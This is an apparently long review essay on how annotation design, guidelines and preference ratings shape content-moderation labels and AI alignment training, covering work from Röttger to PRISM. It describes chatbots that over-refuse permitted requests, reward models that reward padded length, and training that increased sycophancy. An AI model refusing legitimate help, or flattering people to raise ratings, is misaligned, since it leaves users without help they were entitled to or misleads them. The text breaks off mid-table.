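Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that many disputes about labels start because nobody has decided what the labels are for. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs a descriptive task, which asks annotators for their own beliefs, so the dataset works like a survey and disagreement is part of the result. An engineer enforcing a platform's content policy needs a prescriptive task, which asks annotators to apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it, so disagreement means that somebody made a mistake or the rule was unclear.

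The researchers illustrated the difference by having 60 annotators label the same 200 Twitter posts. One group of 20 answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. Their average agreement was 73.9%, but chance alone would have produced about 67%, so kappa was only 0.20. A second group got detailed guidelines and answered whether the post met the criteria for hate speech. They agreed 93.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78.

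A third group answered the same question as the second but got only a short definition. Their kappa was 0.15, no better than for people giving their personal views. Many datasets supply a short definition and then treat the labels as if everyone had applied the same rule. Röttger and colleagues call this an undesirable middle ground, because it neither surveys annotators' beliefs properly nor gets them to apply one belief consistently. Kern's annotators were arguably in this position too, since they got a short definition of each label and a few examples. Detailed guidelines might have made their answers less sensitive to the layout, but neither experiment tested that.

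In *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023), some of the same researchers extended the distinction to data for aligning language models. They added a second choice, between asking broadly which response is better and asking about specific traits. The table gives one of their examples for each combination.

| | Broad question | Specific traits |
|---|---|---|
| **Prescriptive** | OpenAI's summarisation data: which summary is best, with detailed instructions on what makes one good | Google's LaMDA chatbot: traits such as safety, defined by the company |
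| **Descriptive** | A public website where visitors vote for the better of two chatbots' answers | Anthropic's red-teaming data: harm, which the researchers chose not to define |

A dataset's creators can also be unclear about which kind they want. Kirk and colleagues found an early OpenAI paper that called evaluating summaries subjective and, on the same page, described disagreement between labellers as "noise". If the judgments are subjective, averaging them discards information about whose preferences the model will follow.

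### When the annotator is an AI model

In 2023 Kern and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew whether language models were vulnerable to the same effects. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* by giving seven language models the same 3,000 tweets in 12 versions of the task. The versions differed in whether the model was asked for the two labels together or separately, which label came first when they were requested together, whether the model saw tweets one at a time or in groups of six, and whether it also had to state its confidence.

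When a model repeated the same version, its labels were very consistent, with a median kappa of 0.91. Between versions, the median fell to 0.76. Models labelled between 14.5% and 53.0% of the tweets as hate speech, depending on the model and the version. Much of that range came from the choice of model, with GPT-5.4 averaging 18.6% and the older GPT-4o-mini 39.8%. But even GPT-5.4 changed its usual hate speech label on about one tweet in seven when the version changed.

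Changing the form affected the models differently from people. Putting both labels on one screen had lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by about 6 percentage points, but putting both in one request, with offensive language first, raised the models' share by almost 3 points. Grouping the tweets in sixes cut the cost by about 76%, so a developer might well choose it despite its effect on the labels. It lowered the models' offensive share by about 6 points on average, but it raised the hate speech share for three models and lowered it for four. Testing a form on people therefore won't show how a particular model will respond to it.

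Reiter and colleagues also found that the models' labels varied more between versions than people's did, 1.4 times as much for offensive language and 1.9 times as much for hate speech. The comparison is rough because the people and the models saw different sets of versions. The researchers didn't train new models on these labels, so their results can't show how much of the variation would have carried over to such models.

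Other recent studies found similar effects outside hate speech. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), models judged business ideas differently when they scored the criteria together instead of separately, though most differences were small to moderate. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) gave models many items in one prompt and found that accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between the best and worst orders. The researchers arranged items with different labels in deliberate patterns, which is a harsher test than shuffling them.

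Written definitions also affect AI annotators, but the size of the effect depends on the texts. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) had three models label the same texts using competing published definitions. For hate speech, switching definitions changed only 2.9% to 5.0% of the labels, while just rewording one changed 1.4% to 2.2%. For protests, where the researchers had chosen many borderline cases, switching definitions changed 40% to 47%.

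The hate speech figures are small partly because there was little hate speech to find. The researchers drew 600 online comments at random, and no model flagged more than 3.3% of them under any definition. Relative to these low rates, the differences between definitions were large. One model, Gemma, flagged 0.3% of the comments (about 2) under one definition and 2.8% (about 17) under another. A platform that used these labels to decide what to remove would take down many more comments under the second definition.

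A definition also doesn't fully replace the idea of hate speech or toxicity that a model learned in training. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested nine models on five collections of online posts. When a model's first label disagreed with the dataset's, adding definitions or examples corrected it only 34.8% of the time. When the models were given a definition from a different dataset, narrow definitions lowered the share of posts they flagged by up to 12 points, and broad ones raised it by up to 13. The models' stated confidence hardly changed, so it couldn't be used to detect that the definition was the wrong one. None of the nine was a leading model by 2026, and newer ones may follow definitions more closely.

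People who check an AI system's labels don't always fix its mistakes. Beck found that annotators were less likely to correct suggested labels presented as AI-generated when reporting an error also required them to supply the right answer.

### Whether detailed guidelines solve the problem

Detailed guidelines raised kappa from 0.15 to 0.78 in Röttger's experiment, so a platform could argue that the solution is better instructions. But the annotators who had the guidelines agreed because they were applying the same rule, and someone had already decided what the rule should say.

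The instructions in the 2023 experiment, for example, include a sample tweet asking why nobody is boycotting a sports team whose name is a slur for Native Americans. According to the instructions, the tweet isn't hate speech, because the writer is making an anti-racist point, but annotators should label it offensive because it contains the slur. Annotators who follow this rule will agree with one another, and a model trained on their labels may learn that complaining about a slur is offensive. Many people would object to that, including some Native Americans.

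Written guidelines at least let outsiders read the rule about slurs and argue against it, which is much harder when hundreds of annotators each apply their own opinion. Röttger and colleagues count this as a benefit of the prescriptive approach, but warn that the people choosing a rule can ignore minority views if those who hold them aren't involved.

Guidelines also don't settle every case. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) notes that annotators of German hate speech have often disagreed with each other even when given detailed instructions. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) distinguishes cases where the written principles conflict from cases where none of them favours either response. A principle against repeating slurs and a principle in favour of discussing racism openly would conflict over the tweet about the team name. The annotator then has to decide which matters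 more, and the final data doesn't distinguish that decision from one the rules had settled.

Adding another rule can close such a gap, but *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) points out that clarifying an ambiguous policy often means making a value judgment. One example is a ban on "offensive language" that leaves unclear whether people may quote such language for educational purposes. Annotators may disagree because they misread the task, because the wording is vague, or because they hold different values, and a majority vote hides the reason. Oesterling and colleagues try to identify the reason by fitting a simple model to each annotator's past labels, which shows what kinds of content that annotator treats as unsafe. In tests on AI annotators, these models predicted the labels with over 80% accuracy.

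A simpler precaution is to have annotators record which rule they applied. According to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), most prescriptive datasets lose this information. If a platform kept these records and later decided that people may quote a slur to criticise it, the platform could find the affected tweets and relabel only those.

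## Helpfulness and harmlessness as separate labels

Chatbot developers want a model to help its users and avoid causing harm, but these aims can clash. For example, a fully helpful answer to someone planning a bank robbery would be harmful. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected separate data on each aim and then found that the two datasets conflicted.

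For the helpfulness data, annotators asked a model for help with any text-based task. At each turn the model offered two responses, the annotator picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. For the harmlessness data, annotators tried to make the model misbehave (known as red-teaming), for example by asking for help with a crime. They picked the more *harmful* response, and the other response counted as the better one in training.

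The first batch had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, and later batches added 74,000 for helpfulness and 2,000 for harmlessness. Annotators mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Early in the project, about 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the data. Annotators could mark how strongly they preferred a response, and the researchers dropped the weakest preferences, so the data contain no ties and probably few near-ties.

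### Worse than a coin toss

The researchers trained reward models on different mixtures of the two datasets, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness. A reward model trained on only one dataset did much worse than chance at predicting annotators' choices in the other.

The datasets also contained different requests, so that result doesn't prove the two values are opposed. Preferring the response that does what the user asks is a good rule for ordinary requests but a bad one for red-teaming. A reward model that learns this rule from the first dataset will fail on the second. To do well on both, it only has to tell the two kinds of request apart.

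Bai and colleagues suggest that reward models trained on both datasets may do this, and the larger ones were better at it. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model, with 13 million parameters, and by only 1.5% for the largest, with 52 billion. A bigger model can tell a bank robber from a bank customer, though it can't remove a conflict between the two values. Adding a third dataset about the quality of summaries didn't make large reward models worse, so mixing tasks wasn't in itself the problem.

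Many early versions of the chatbots had a similar problem and told users to seek professional help whenever they expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this partly to their data. A reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough to score well on a red-teaming prompt, and it is easier to learn than being useful. The researchers would have preferred a model that explained why a request was harmful and perhaps talked the person out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator".

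But the data hardly showed what a hostage negotiator would say, because annotators picked the worse response at every turn and each red-teaming conversation continued from it. The researchers chose this design to explore the model's weaknesses fully. They also tried asking annotators to provoke the model while picking its least harmful reply, but some people found that confusing and made mistakes.

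Using more helpfulness prompts in the final stage of training partly solved the problem. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, reports that the model trained on both datasets was significantly more harmless than the one trained only on helpfulness. Bai and colleagues found that the model trained on both was still very helpful, and they advised other developers to have annotators pick the better response in red-teaming too.

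### Three answers to a question about medicine

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller is too much. It could refuse to answer. It could give the safe daily maximum, the warning signs of an overdose and the amount likely to kill. Or it could replace the lethal amount with the phone number of a poison helpline and keep the rest.

First, suppose annotators see only the refusal and the full answer. Ninety out of 100 find the full answer more helpful, and 90 out of 100 find the refusal less harmful. The Bradley–Terry formula turns each result into a score difference of ln(90/10) ≈ 2.2, in opposite directions. With only two answers, the two labels must either favour the same answer or oppose each other, so gaining helpfulness appears to require giving up harmlessness. If a developer adds the weighted scores together, the answer favoured by the more heavily weighted label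 will score higher.

Now add the third answer. Suppose 60 out of 100 still find the full answer more helpful than this one, and 55 out of 100 still find the refusal less harmful. If the formula fits, the scores are:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Full detail | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Useful, without the lethal amount | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.8 |

The developer's choice of weight decided which of two answers won, but it hardly matters once there is a third, because the third answer wins as long as helpfulness gets between about 10% and 83% of the total weight. Most of the apparent trade-off came from which answers the annotators happened to see.

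Some of the conflict remains, because the full answer is still slightly more helpful than the third and the refusal is still slightly safer. A toxicologist who needs to know the lethal amount would get little from the third answer. Some requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe, may have no useful part that is safe to give. In those cases the values themselves conflict, and widening the range of candidate responses won't change that.

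Anthropic's red-teaming question could have counted against the third answer even when annotators saw it. Asked whether the refusal or the third answer was more harmful, many would probably pick the third answer because it discusses overdoses. The reward model would then learn to score the refusal higher. The question also makes it easy to overlook the harm a refusal can do, for instance to a parent whose child has just swallowed some pills. Annotators were free to count that as harm, but they were playing attackers and may have been less likely to think of such a parent.

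### Two labels for the same responses

*BeaverTails* (2023) avoids one of these problems with a dataset that, according to *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023), has separate helpfulness and harmlessness preferences for the same responses to red-teaming prompts. Scores from its helpfulness model were not significantly correlated with whether a response was safe. If the two values were generally opposed, unsafe responses should have scored as more helpful. An average can hide a conflict on particular topics, but this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that more helpful responses are nearly always less safe.

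*Safe RLHF* (2023) introduced a training method that uses such labels to train a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that the cost model is trained on comparisons of which response is safer and on a "safe" or "unsafe" label for each response. The safety labels set the zero point of the cost scale, which comparisons alone can't do, so that unsafe responses score above zero and safe ones below.

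Training then looks for the behaviour with the highest expected reward whose expected cost stays within a limit d:

$$\max \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \leq d$$

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's response, r is the reward and c is the cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains that, in practice, the algorithm maximises r − λ(c − d), where λ is the weight on harm and d is the limit on average cost. The algorithm raises λ when the average cost is above d, which penalises harmful responses more, and lowers it when the average cost is below d. The developer has to choose d but doesn't have to guess the right λ in advance.

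Because the limit applies to an average, safe responses can offset dangerous ones. Suppose the refusal in the painkiller example has a cost of −1, the full answer has a cost of +1, and the limit is 0. A system that refuses half the time and gives the lethal amount the other half meets the limit exactly. Even if the system can also give the third answer, at a cost of −0.8, the best policy within the limit still gives the full answer about 44% of the time, assuming the rewards are the helpfulness scores in the table. Lowering the limit to −0.8 makes the third answer the best choice every time.

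*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that try to close this gap. One replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence safety guarantee, and the other constrains the whole distribution of costs.

The early results are now mostly of historical interest. *BeaverTails* reported that this kind of training lowered the harm scores of responses by Alpaca-7B, a small open model from 2023, to red-teaming prompts. But the scores came from the project's own cost model, and the training was meant to lower scores of that kind. The result shows that the optimisation worked, but not how much safer people would have found the responses.

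Separate labels do have a clear advantage over a single label for the better response. Suppose annotators split evenly between the full answer about painkillers and the one without the lethal amount. From a single label, a developer couldn't tell whether the annotators disagreed about which answer was more useful or about how much the danger mattered. Two labels could show this, and the developer could then use the same data to set a strict limit on harm for a children's app and a looser one for hospital staff.

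A developer may mistake a conflict in the data for a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, and settle for a model that refuses too much. If all the safe responses in the data are refusals, adjusting λ can only change how often the model refuses. Asking annotators to choose the best response overall, as Bai and colleagues planned to do next, would help, but only if the options include a good one.

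### Training a model to give the third answer

OpenAI used to train the models behind ChatGPT to judge a user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that this approach was fragile. They gave o3, an OpenAI model, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one.

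Their replacement, "safe completions", evaluates the response rather than the user's intent. The model first learns to choose between three kinds of response. It answers harmless questions directly. When a topic is restricted but not forbidden, it gives general guidance without operational detail. When it can't safely give even partial help, it refuses, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives.

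Reinforcement learning then refines this behaviour. Each response gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s$$

In the painkiller example, suppose the full answer has h = 1 and s = 0, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets 0.1, and the third answer, with h = 0.8 and s = 1, gets 0.8. No amount of helpfulness can make up for a safety score of 0. But a response with a minor violation can still get a higher reward if it is more helpful. With h = 1 and s = 0.85, it would get 0.85, more than the third answer.

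OpenAI also changed what the labels meant. Helpfulness now includes "indirect" helpfulness, so a clear refusal with good alternatives can score highly. For illicit behaviour, the old policy was to refuse requests for advice or instructions on wrongdoing. The new one depends on whether the response would make harm materially easier, so the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work. Both changes seem sensible, but they reduce the conflict between the labels before any training. Measuring how much the training itself reduced the trade-off would require scoring the old and new models by the same definitions.

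Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses per prompt from each model. They compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differed in many ways, and two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. In the second comparison, safe completions made responses safer on "dual-use" prompts, which have both legitimate and dangerous uses. The two models were similarly safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious prompts. Across the experiments, safe-completion training also made models substantially more helpful and their remaining mistakes less severe.

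The researchers averaged helpfulness only over responses that the grader had marked safe. If a model either complies or refuses, this excludes many of its full answers to dual-use prompts and leaves mostly refusals in its average. The average fairly measures how useful a model's safe responses are, but the two models' averages may cover different prompts, so the helpfulness result needs some care.

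*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work by other researchers that also trains models to offer explanations and safer alternatives instead of just refusing.

### From two labels to five values

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values in order to use good judgment where instructions run out. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the five are:

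- faithfulness to human intent, which means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it
- harm minimisation, which means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences
- honesty and transparency about what the model knows, does and is unsure of
- human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves
- care, which includes attention to the circumstances of everyone affected and reliable work

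Helpfulness isn't on the list, although several of its five items cover parts of it. A longer list can capture distinctions that two labels miss. Suppose one chatbot tells the person asking about painkillers that it has left out the lethal amount, and another gives the same information but implies that its answer is complete. The two might get the same scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, but only the first is honest.

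For its 2022 data, Anthropic treated honesty as part of helpfulness. It told annotators that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check many facts. On a separate test, the reward model made three high-confidence mistakes, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. A separate honesty label could have revealed this trade-off if annotators had checked the facts.

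More values also create more possible conflicts, since two values form only one pair but five form ten. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, calls the five "frequently in conflict" and complains that many of the new examples are too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. The Spec does address some real conflicts. For instance, it says the model may help a user think again before sending an angry email, but shouldn't treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made.

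Earlier versions had sections called "love humanity" and "be curious", which OpenAI removed along with what it called style guidance. Mowshowitz also objects to this classification, arguing that loving humanity isn't a matter of style. If he is right, OpenAI removed a value by classifying it as style, before anyone had weighed it against the other values.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The company is exploring new ways to train models on the five values but hasn't published results, so it is too early to say whether this works better than training on two labels.

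### An audit with its own categories

Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) investigated which values are in the data that developers already use. In *Value Imprint*, they assigned one of seven values by hand to each of 6,501 preferences from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

| Value | Share of preferences |
|---|---|
| Information seeking | 36.96% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.75% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.52% |
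| Civility and tolerance | 7.61% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.09% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.94% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.12% |

They concluded that the data emphasise information over social values such as justice. They then trained a language model to apply the same labels to the whole Anthropic dataset and two others, and the two information categories were again the most common. People checked 500 of the model's labels and judged 84% correct.

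The seven values are themselves a category scheme. The researchers searched nine academic journals, mostly in philosophy, for "human value". They gave each paper they selected one value based on its main theme, then grouped similar values. Anthropic had collected the data to measure helpfulness and harmlessness, but the scheme puts helpfulness in the same category as empathy and avoiding harm under duty. The question about painkillers could count as information seeking, well-being or duty, but it can have only one label. Using a different list, or allowing more than one label, might have produced a very different ranking.

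The five annotators agreed closely on a trial set of 200 preferences, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. As with the hate speech guidelines, this shows that they applied the scheme consistently but not that it was the right one.

The subjects a dataset covers are also different from the values it rewards. Obi and colleagues analysed both the responses that annotators chose and the ones they rejected. If both responses to the painkiller question count as information seeking, the pair adds to that category's total but doesn't teach a reward model whether to value information. The audit is still useful for finding subjects that rarely come up. For example, only about 200 of the 6,501 preferences fell under justice and rights. To find out which values the training rewards, an auditor would have to label how each chosen response differs from the rejected one.

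## What the PRISM survey asked and what its ratings rewarded

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) carried out roughly this kind of audit in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. They used PRISM, a public dataset that records what people said they wanted from AI responses and how the same people scored actual responses. For each prompt, they measured how the responses differed and identified which differences went with higher scores.

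*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports data collected in late 2023 from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants first filled in a survey with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". They responded by moving a slider between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree", and the researchers recorded its position as a number from 0 to 100.

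Each person then held about six conversations. In each, they typed an opening message, and up to four models from a pool of 21 answered it. The person scored each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the model they had scored highest. Afterwards they rated how well the chosen response had done on seven of the survey's attributes, and how much each attribute had mattered in choosing it.

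In the survey, people rated helpfulness (90 on average), factuality (89) and fluency (87) highest, followed by safety (81), covering several viewpoints (76), creativity (70) and reflecting the person's own values (54). The survey had no sliders for length, formatting or refusals. The researchers had told the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, partly so that length wouldn't affect the scores.

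### Length, lists and refusals

Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 opening responses scored by 1,396 people. They compared each response only with others to the same message, so a person's habit of scoring generously did not affect the results. They also adjusted for which model wrote the response and where it appeared on the screen.

For each of the seven attributes, the analysis used a stand-in computed from the text. The stand-in for factuality was a count of numbers and capitalised words, and the one for safety was a count of cautious phrases. The analysis also included five features that the survey hadn't covered. For some of the features, the table shows how much the score (out of 100) changed when a response had one standard deviation more of that feature.

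| Feature of the response | Surveyed attribute it stands in for | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Freedom from defects such as cut-off text | Fluency | +1.58 |
| Phrases of caution | Safety | +0.05 |

Which model wrote a response and where the response appeared on the screen together explained 19.5% of the variation in scores. Adding the seven stand-ins raised this to 22.6%, and adding the five unlisted features instead raised it slightly more, to 23.1%. With everything included, nearly three quarters of the variation was still unexplained.

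Kirk and colleagues reported in 2024 that longer responses scored higher and refusals lower. The newer analysis directly compares these effects with the attributes people had said they cared about. Length came first even though the models were meant to stay under 50 words.

### Giving length the credit for accuracy

Participants also found longer responses more factual and informative, so they may have rated them highly for those qualities rather than for their length. We therefore can't conclude that people care more about length than about facts.

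Suppose raters care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1, and don't care about length at all. Put both on a standardised scale, and suppose they correlate at 0.6, because longer answers tend to contain more correct information. A linear model that sees only length will give it this weight:

$$b_{\text{length}} = w_{\text{length}} + \rho \, w_{\text{accuracy}} = 0 + 0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$$

Here the w's are the raters' true weights and ρ is the correlation. This works as a prediction because longer answers of this sort do get higher scores. It becomes a problem when a developer trains an AI system to raise the predicted score. If the system pads its answers by two standard deviations without adding facts, the model predicts a gain of 1.2, but the raters see no improvement.

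Omitting one attribute can also hide people's preferences about another. If raters dislike length, with a weight of −0.6, the same formula gives −0.6 + 0.6 = 0, and the developer would conclude that they don't mind long answers.

Adding accuracy to the model fixes this only if the developer can measure accuracy well. Suppose the available measure correlates with true accuracy at 0.5, and its errors are unrelated to length. The model then gives the accuracy measure a weight of 0.35 and length a weight of 0.49. These weights would suggest that people care more about length than accuracy, even if they don't care about length. Crude measures could produce much the same pattern in the table above.

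A reward model is given the whole response, so in principle it can learn to recognise accuracy, but it learns from raters, who often can't recognise accuracy themselves. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, checked a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 in which the model made factual claims. Nine of those contained at least one error, and in two cases the user picked the response with the most mistakes.

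*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of training a small Llama model on these PRISM ratings. In 2025, 530 of the original participants returned to compare versions of the model without knowing which was which. The trained versions' first responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original model. On a 10-point scale, an AI grader rated the trained versions 0.50 points higher for sycophancy (readiness to agree and flatter), 0.63 higher for inclination to act like a friend, and 0.46 higher for specificity.

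Participants preferred the trained versions, although the advantage shrank considerably after the researchers controlled for length. Participants rewarded specificity about twice as much as sycophancy, so training on their ratings didn't simply instill bad habits. But it also increased sycophancy and friendliness, neither of which had a slider in the survey.

### Whether people meant what they said

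With the text stand-ins, Chen and colleagues found almost no sign that people who rated an attribute as more important gave it more weight when scoring. They attributed much of this gap between stated importance and scoring to measurement, so it doesn't necessarily mean that people don't know what they want.

Most of the stand-ins didn't match what readers perceived. Responses with more numbers and capitalised words hardly seemed more factual to them, and cautious phrases didn't make a response seem safer. A person who cared deeply about factuality could therefore have no reason to rate a response higher for its capitalised words.

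The researchers therefore built a second measure from people's perceptions. They averaged how half of the participants rated each model on each attribute, then looked at the scores given by the other half. People who cared relatively more about creativity, for example, gave relatively higher scores to models that other people had found creative. On average, the link between priorities and scores was 0.93 with this measure and 0.08 with the text stand-ins. When the researchers matched each priority with the wrong attribute, the average was −0.06.

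The measurement explanation is convincing for the stand-ins, but it is probably incomplete. An average over many raters is steadier than a word count from a single response, and that alone could strengthen the link. The models' reputations on the seven attributes also rose and fell together, so a model's reputation for creativity mostly reflected its general quality. After the researchers removed the effect of general quality, the link fell from 0.93 to 0.29. They accept that averaging may account for part of the result.

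Better measures of the seven attributes would still have revealed little about how much participants cared about length. Some participants brought up length themselves in written comments after each conversation. Based on automatic text-matching rules, 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% asked for shorter ones. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. Participants' relative priorities among the seven attributes had no detectable connection with how much weight they gave length.

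The rules caught only about a fifth of such requests, and around a quarter of the comments they flagged were false positives, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Even so, the researchers would probably have learned more about this preference from one slider about length than from the seven they had.

Asking people why they chose a response wouldn't have exposed the role of length either. The reasons they gave were closely related to how well they thought the response had done on the named attribute, but had little relation to its measured features. Someone who picked the longest response might sincerely say it was the most informative.

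### Predicting one person's choices

A developer might hope to use people's stated priorities to tailor an assistant to each person. Chen and colleagues tested this by predicting which of two responses a person would score higher in a conversation left out of the training data. A simple model trained on everyone's data was right 65.8% of the time.

Adding personal information improved prediction accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct prediction per 1,000 pairs of responses. Replacing the simple model with a more flexible one, still without personal information, improved accuracy by 1.11 points, or about 11 more correct predictions per 1,000 pairs. Stated priorities produced no detectable gain, and demographic details made the predictions slightly worse.

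People differed in how much they valued length. On the researchers' scale, the weight people gave to it averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If those weights follow a bell curve, about one person in 11 prefers the shorter response when everything else is equal. A reward model trained on everyone's ratings would push the system towards longer answers for those people too.

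It is hard to tell who they are from six conversations. When the researchers split each person's conversations randomly in half and estimated the weights from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. More data per person might make personal information much more useful.

*PRISM-X* found a similarly small benefit with real users. Participants chose among four models' first responses, so each model would have won 25% of the time by chance. The model adapted to the individual won 31.8% of the time, and the model trained on everyone's ratings won 28.5%. After longer conversations, participants' rankings no longer clearly favored either of these two models over the other.

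### One greeting, three scores

The scores may also be unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in PRISM where one person had scored nearly the same thing twice. They found 683 pairs, and in 136 of them (19.9%) the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator saw a model answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions, and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

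The 19.9% figure overstates what the data can show because only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical responses. Nearly all the others had the same prompt but different responses, which can deserve different scores.

The researchers then took the 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were all the same and sorted them by cause. They attributed 25 to the lack of a real opinion and 14 to preferences that people had constructed on the spot. In one of the 14, a person rated a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. They attributed four more cases to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled view.

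Nobody interviewed the annotators, so these labels are judgments about the content. The researchers classed every greeting and thank-you as lacking an opinion because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores. Another possible explanation is that PRISM showed up to four opening responses at once, so the same greeting could have been the best on one screen and the worst on another. The researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so we can't tell from these cases how common each cause is among ratings in general.

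### Ratings of harm

For a second test, Ghafouri and colleagues used *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100. Li, Mire and colleagues had an AI model write prompts at graded levels of harm and deliberately chose many from the middle, where people disagree most.

Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate its boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. It is hard to think of a view about harm that would justify both ratings.

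There were only three pairs, though, and the rate varied widely among them. It was 24.2% for the reactor prompts, 22.2% for two about reverse-engineering an app, and 5.0% for two about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and that decision is debatable for the app prompts, since only one of them ruled out exploiting the app's weaknesses.

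The paper's most prominent result is that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, in a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote. The appendix suggests a smaller effect. When the researchers kept only the more consistent half of the annotators, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and when they kept only the less consistent half, it changed on 11. The 18.6% figure seems to be the sum of the two counts, because 28 out of 150 is 18.7%.

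The way they measured inconsistency is a bigger problem. For each theme, such as self-harm, they compared the spread of a person's ratings with the spread in random selections of that person's ratings. Someone who rates every self-harm prompt near 90 therefore counts as consistent, while someone who gives 10 to a question about warning signs and 95 to a request for methods can count as inconsistent, even though Li and colleagues wanted annotators to tell such prompts apart.

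This may also explain why the "consistent" annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. Some of them may have rated everything on an alarming subject as harmful.

### Better noise models, inattention and other replies

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that better statistics would not solve the problem. For example, a Bradley–Terry model that treats some annotators as noisier than others would still treat all inconsistency as the same kind of noise. They say the developer should discard an answer from someone who has no opinion, but an answer from someone whose opinion depends on the context may still be useful. That seems right. They also argue that the errors lean towards leniency and so won't average out, but this argument relies on the doubtful measure of inconsistency.

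Inattention is a simpler explanation, and it may account for many of the inconsistent scores for greetings. The researchers point out that inconsistency persists among people who passed attention checks and varies with the content and wording of the prompt, but a generally careful person may still click carelessly when scoring "Hi there!". The researchers say they don't know how common these problems are in other datasets, or whether removing inconsistent answers would produce a better reward model.

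Other studies suggest that much of the instability is real. In *PRISM-X*, people both scored and ranked the four models after each set of conversations, and their top-scored model was also their top-ranked one only 68.8% of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat comparisons of AI responses after three days. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and in only 58.6% of those where their first preference had been slight. The test was tiny, but 68.0% is well below the 86% to 88% that Boerstler and colleagues found for contested choices between kidney patients.

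### What people wrote without a list

The PRISM survey also asked participants to describe, in a few sentences of their own, how an AI should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted all 1,500 answers into categories. The table pairs some of their results with the closest sliders, though the matches are approximate.

| What people asked for | Share who wrote it | Closest slider, with average importance |
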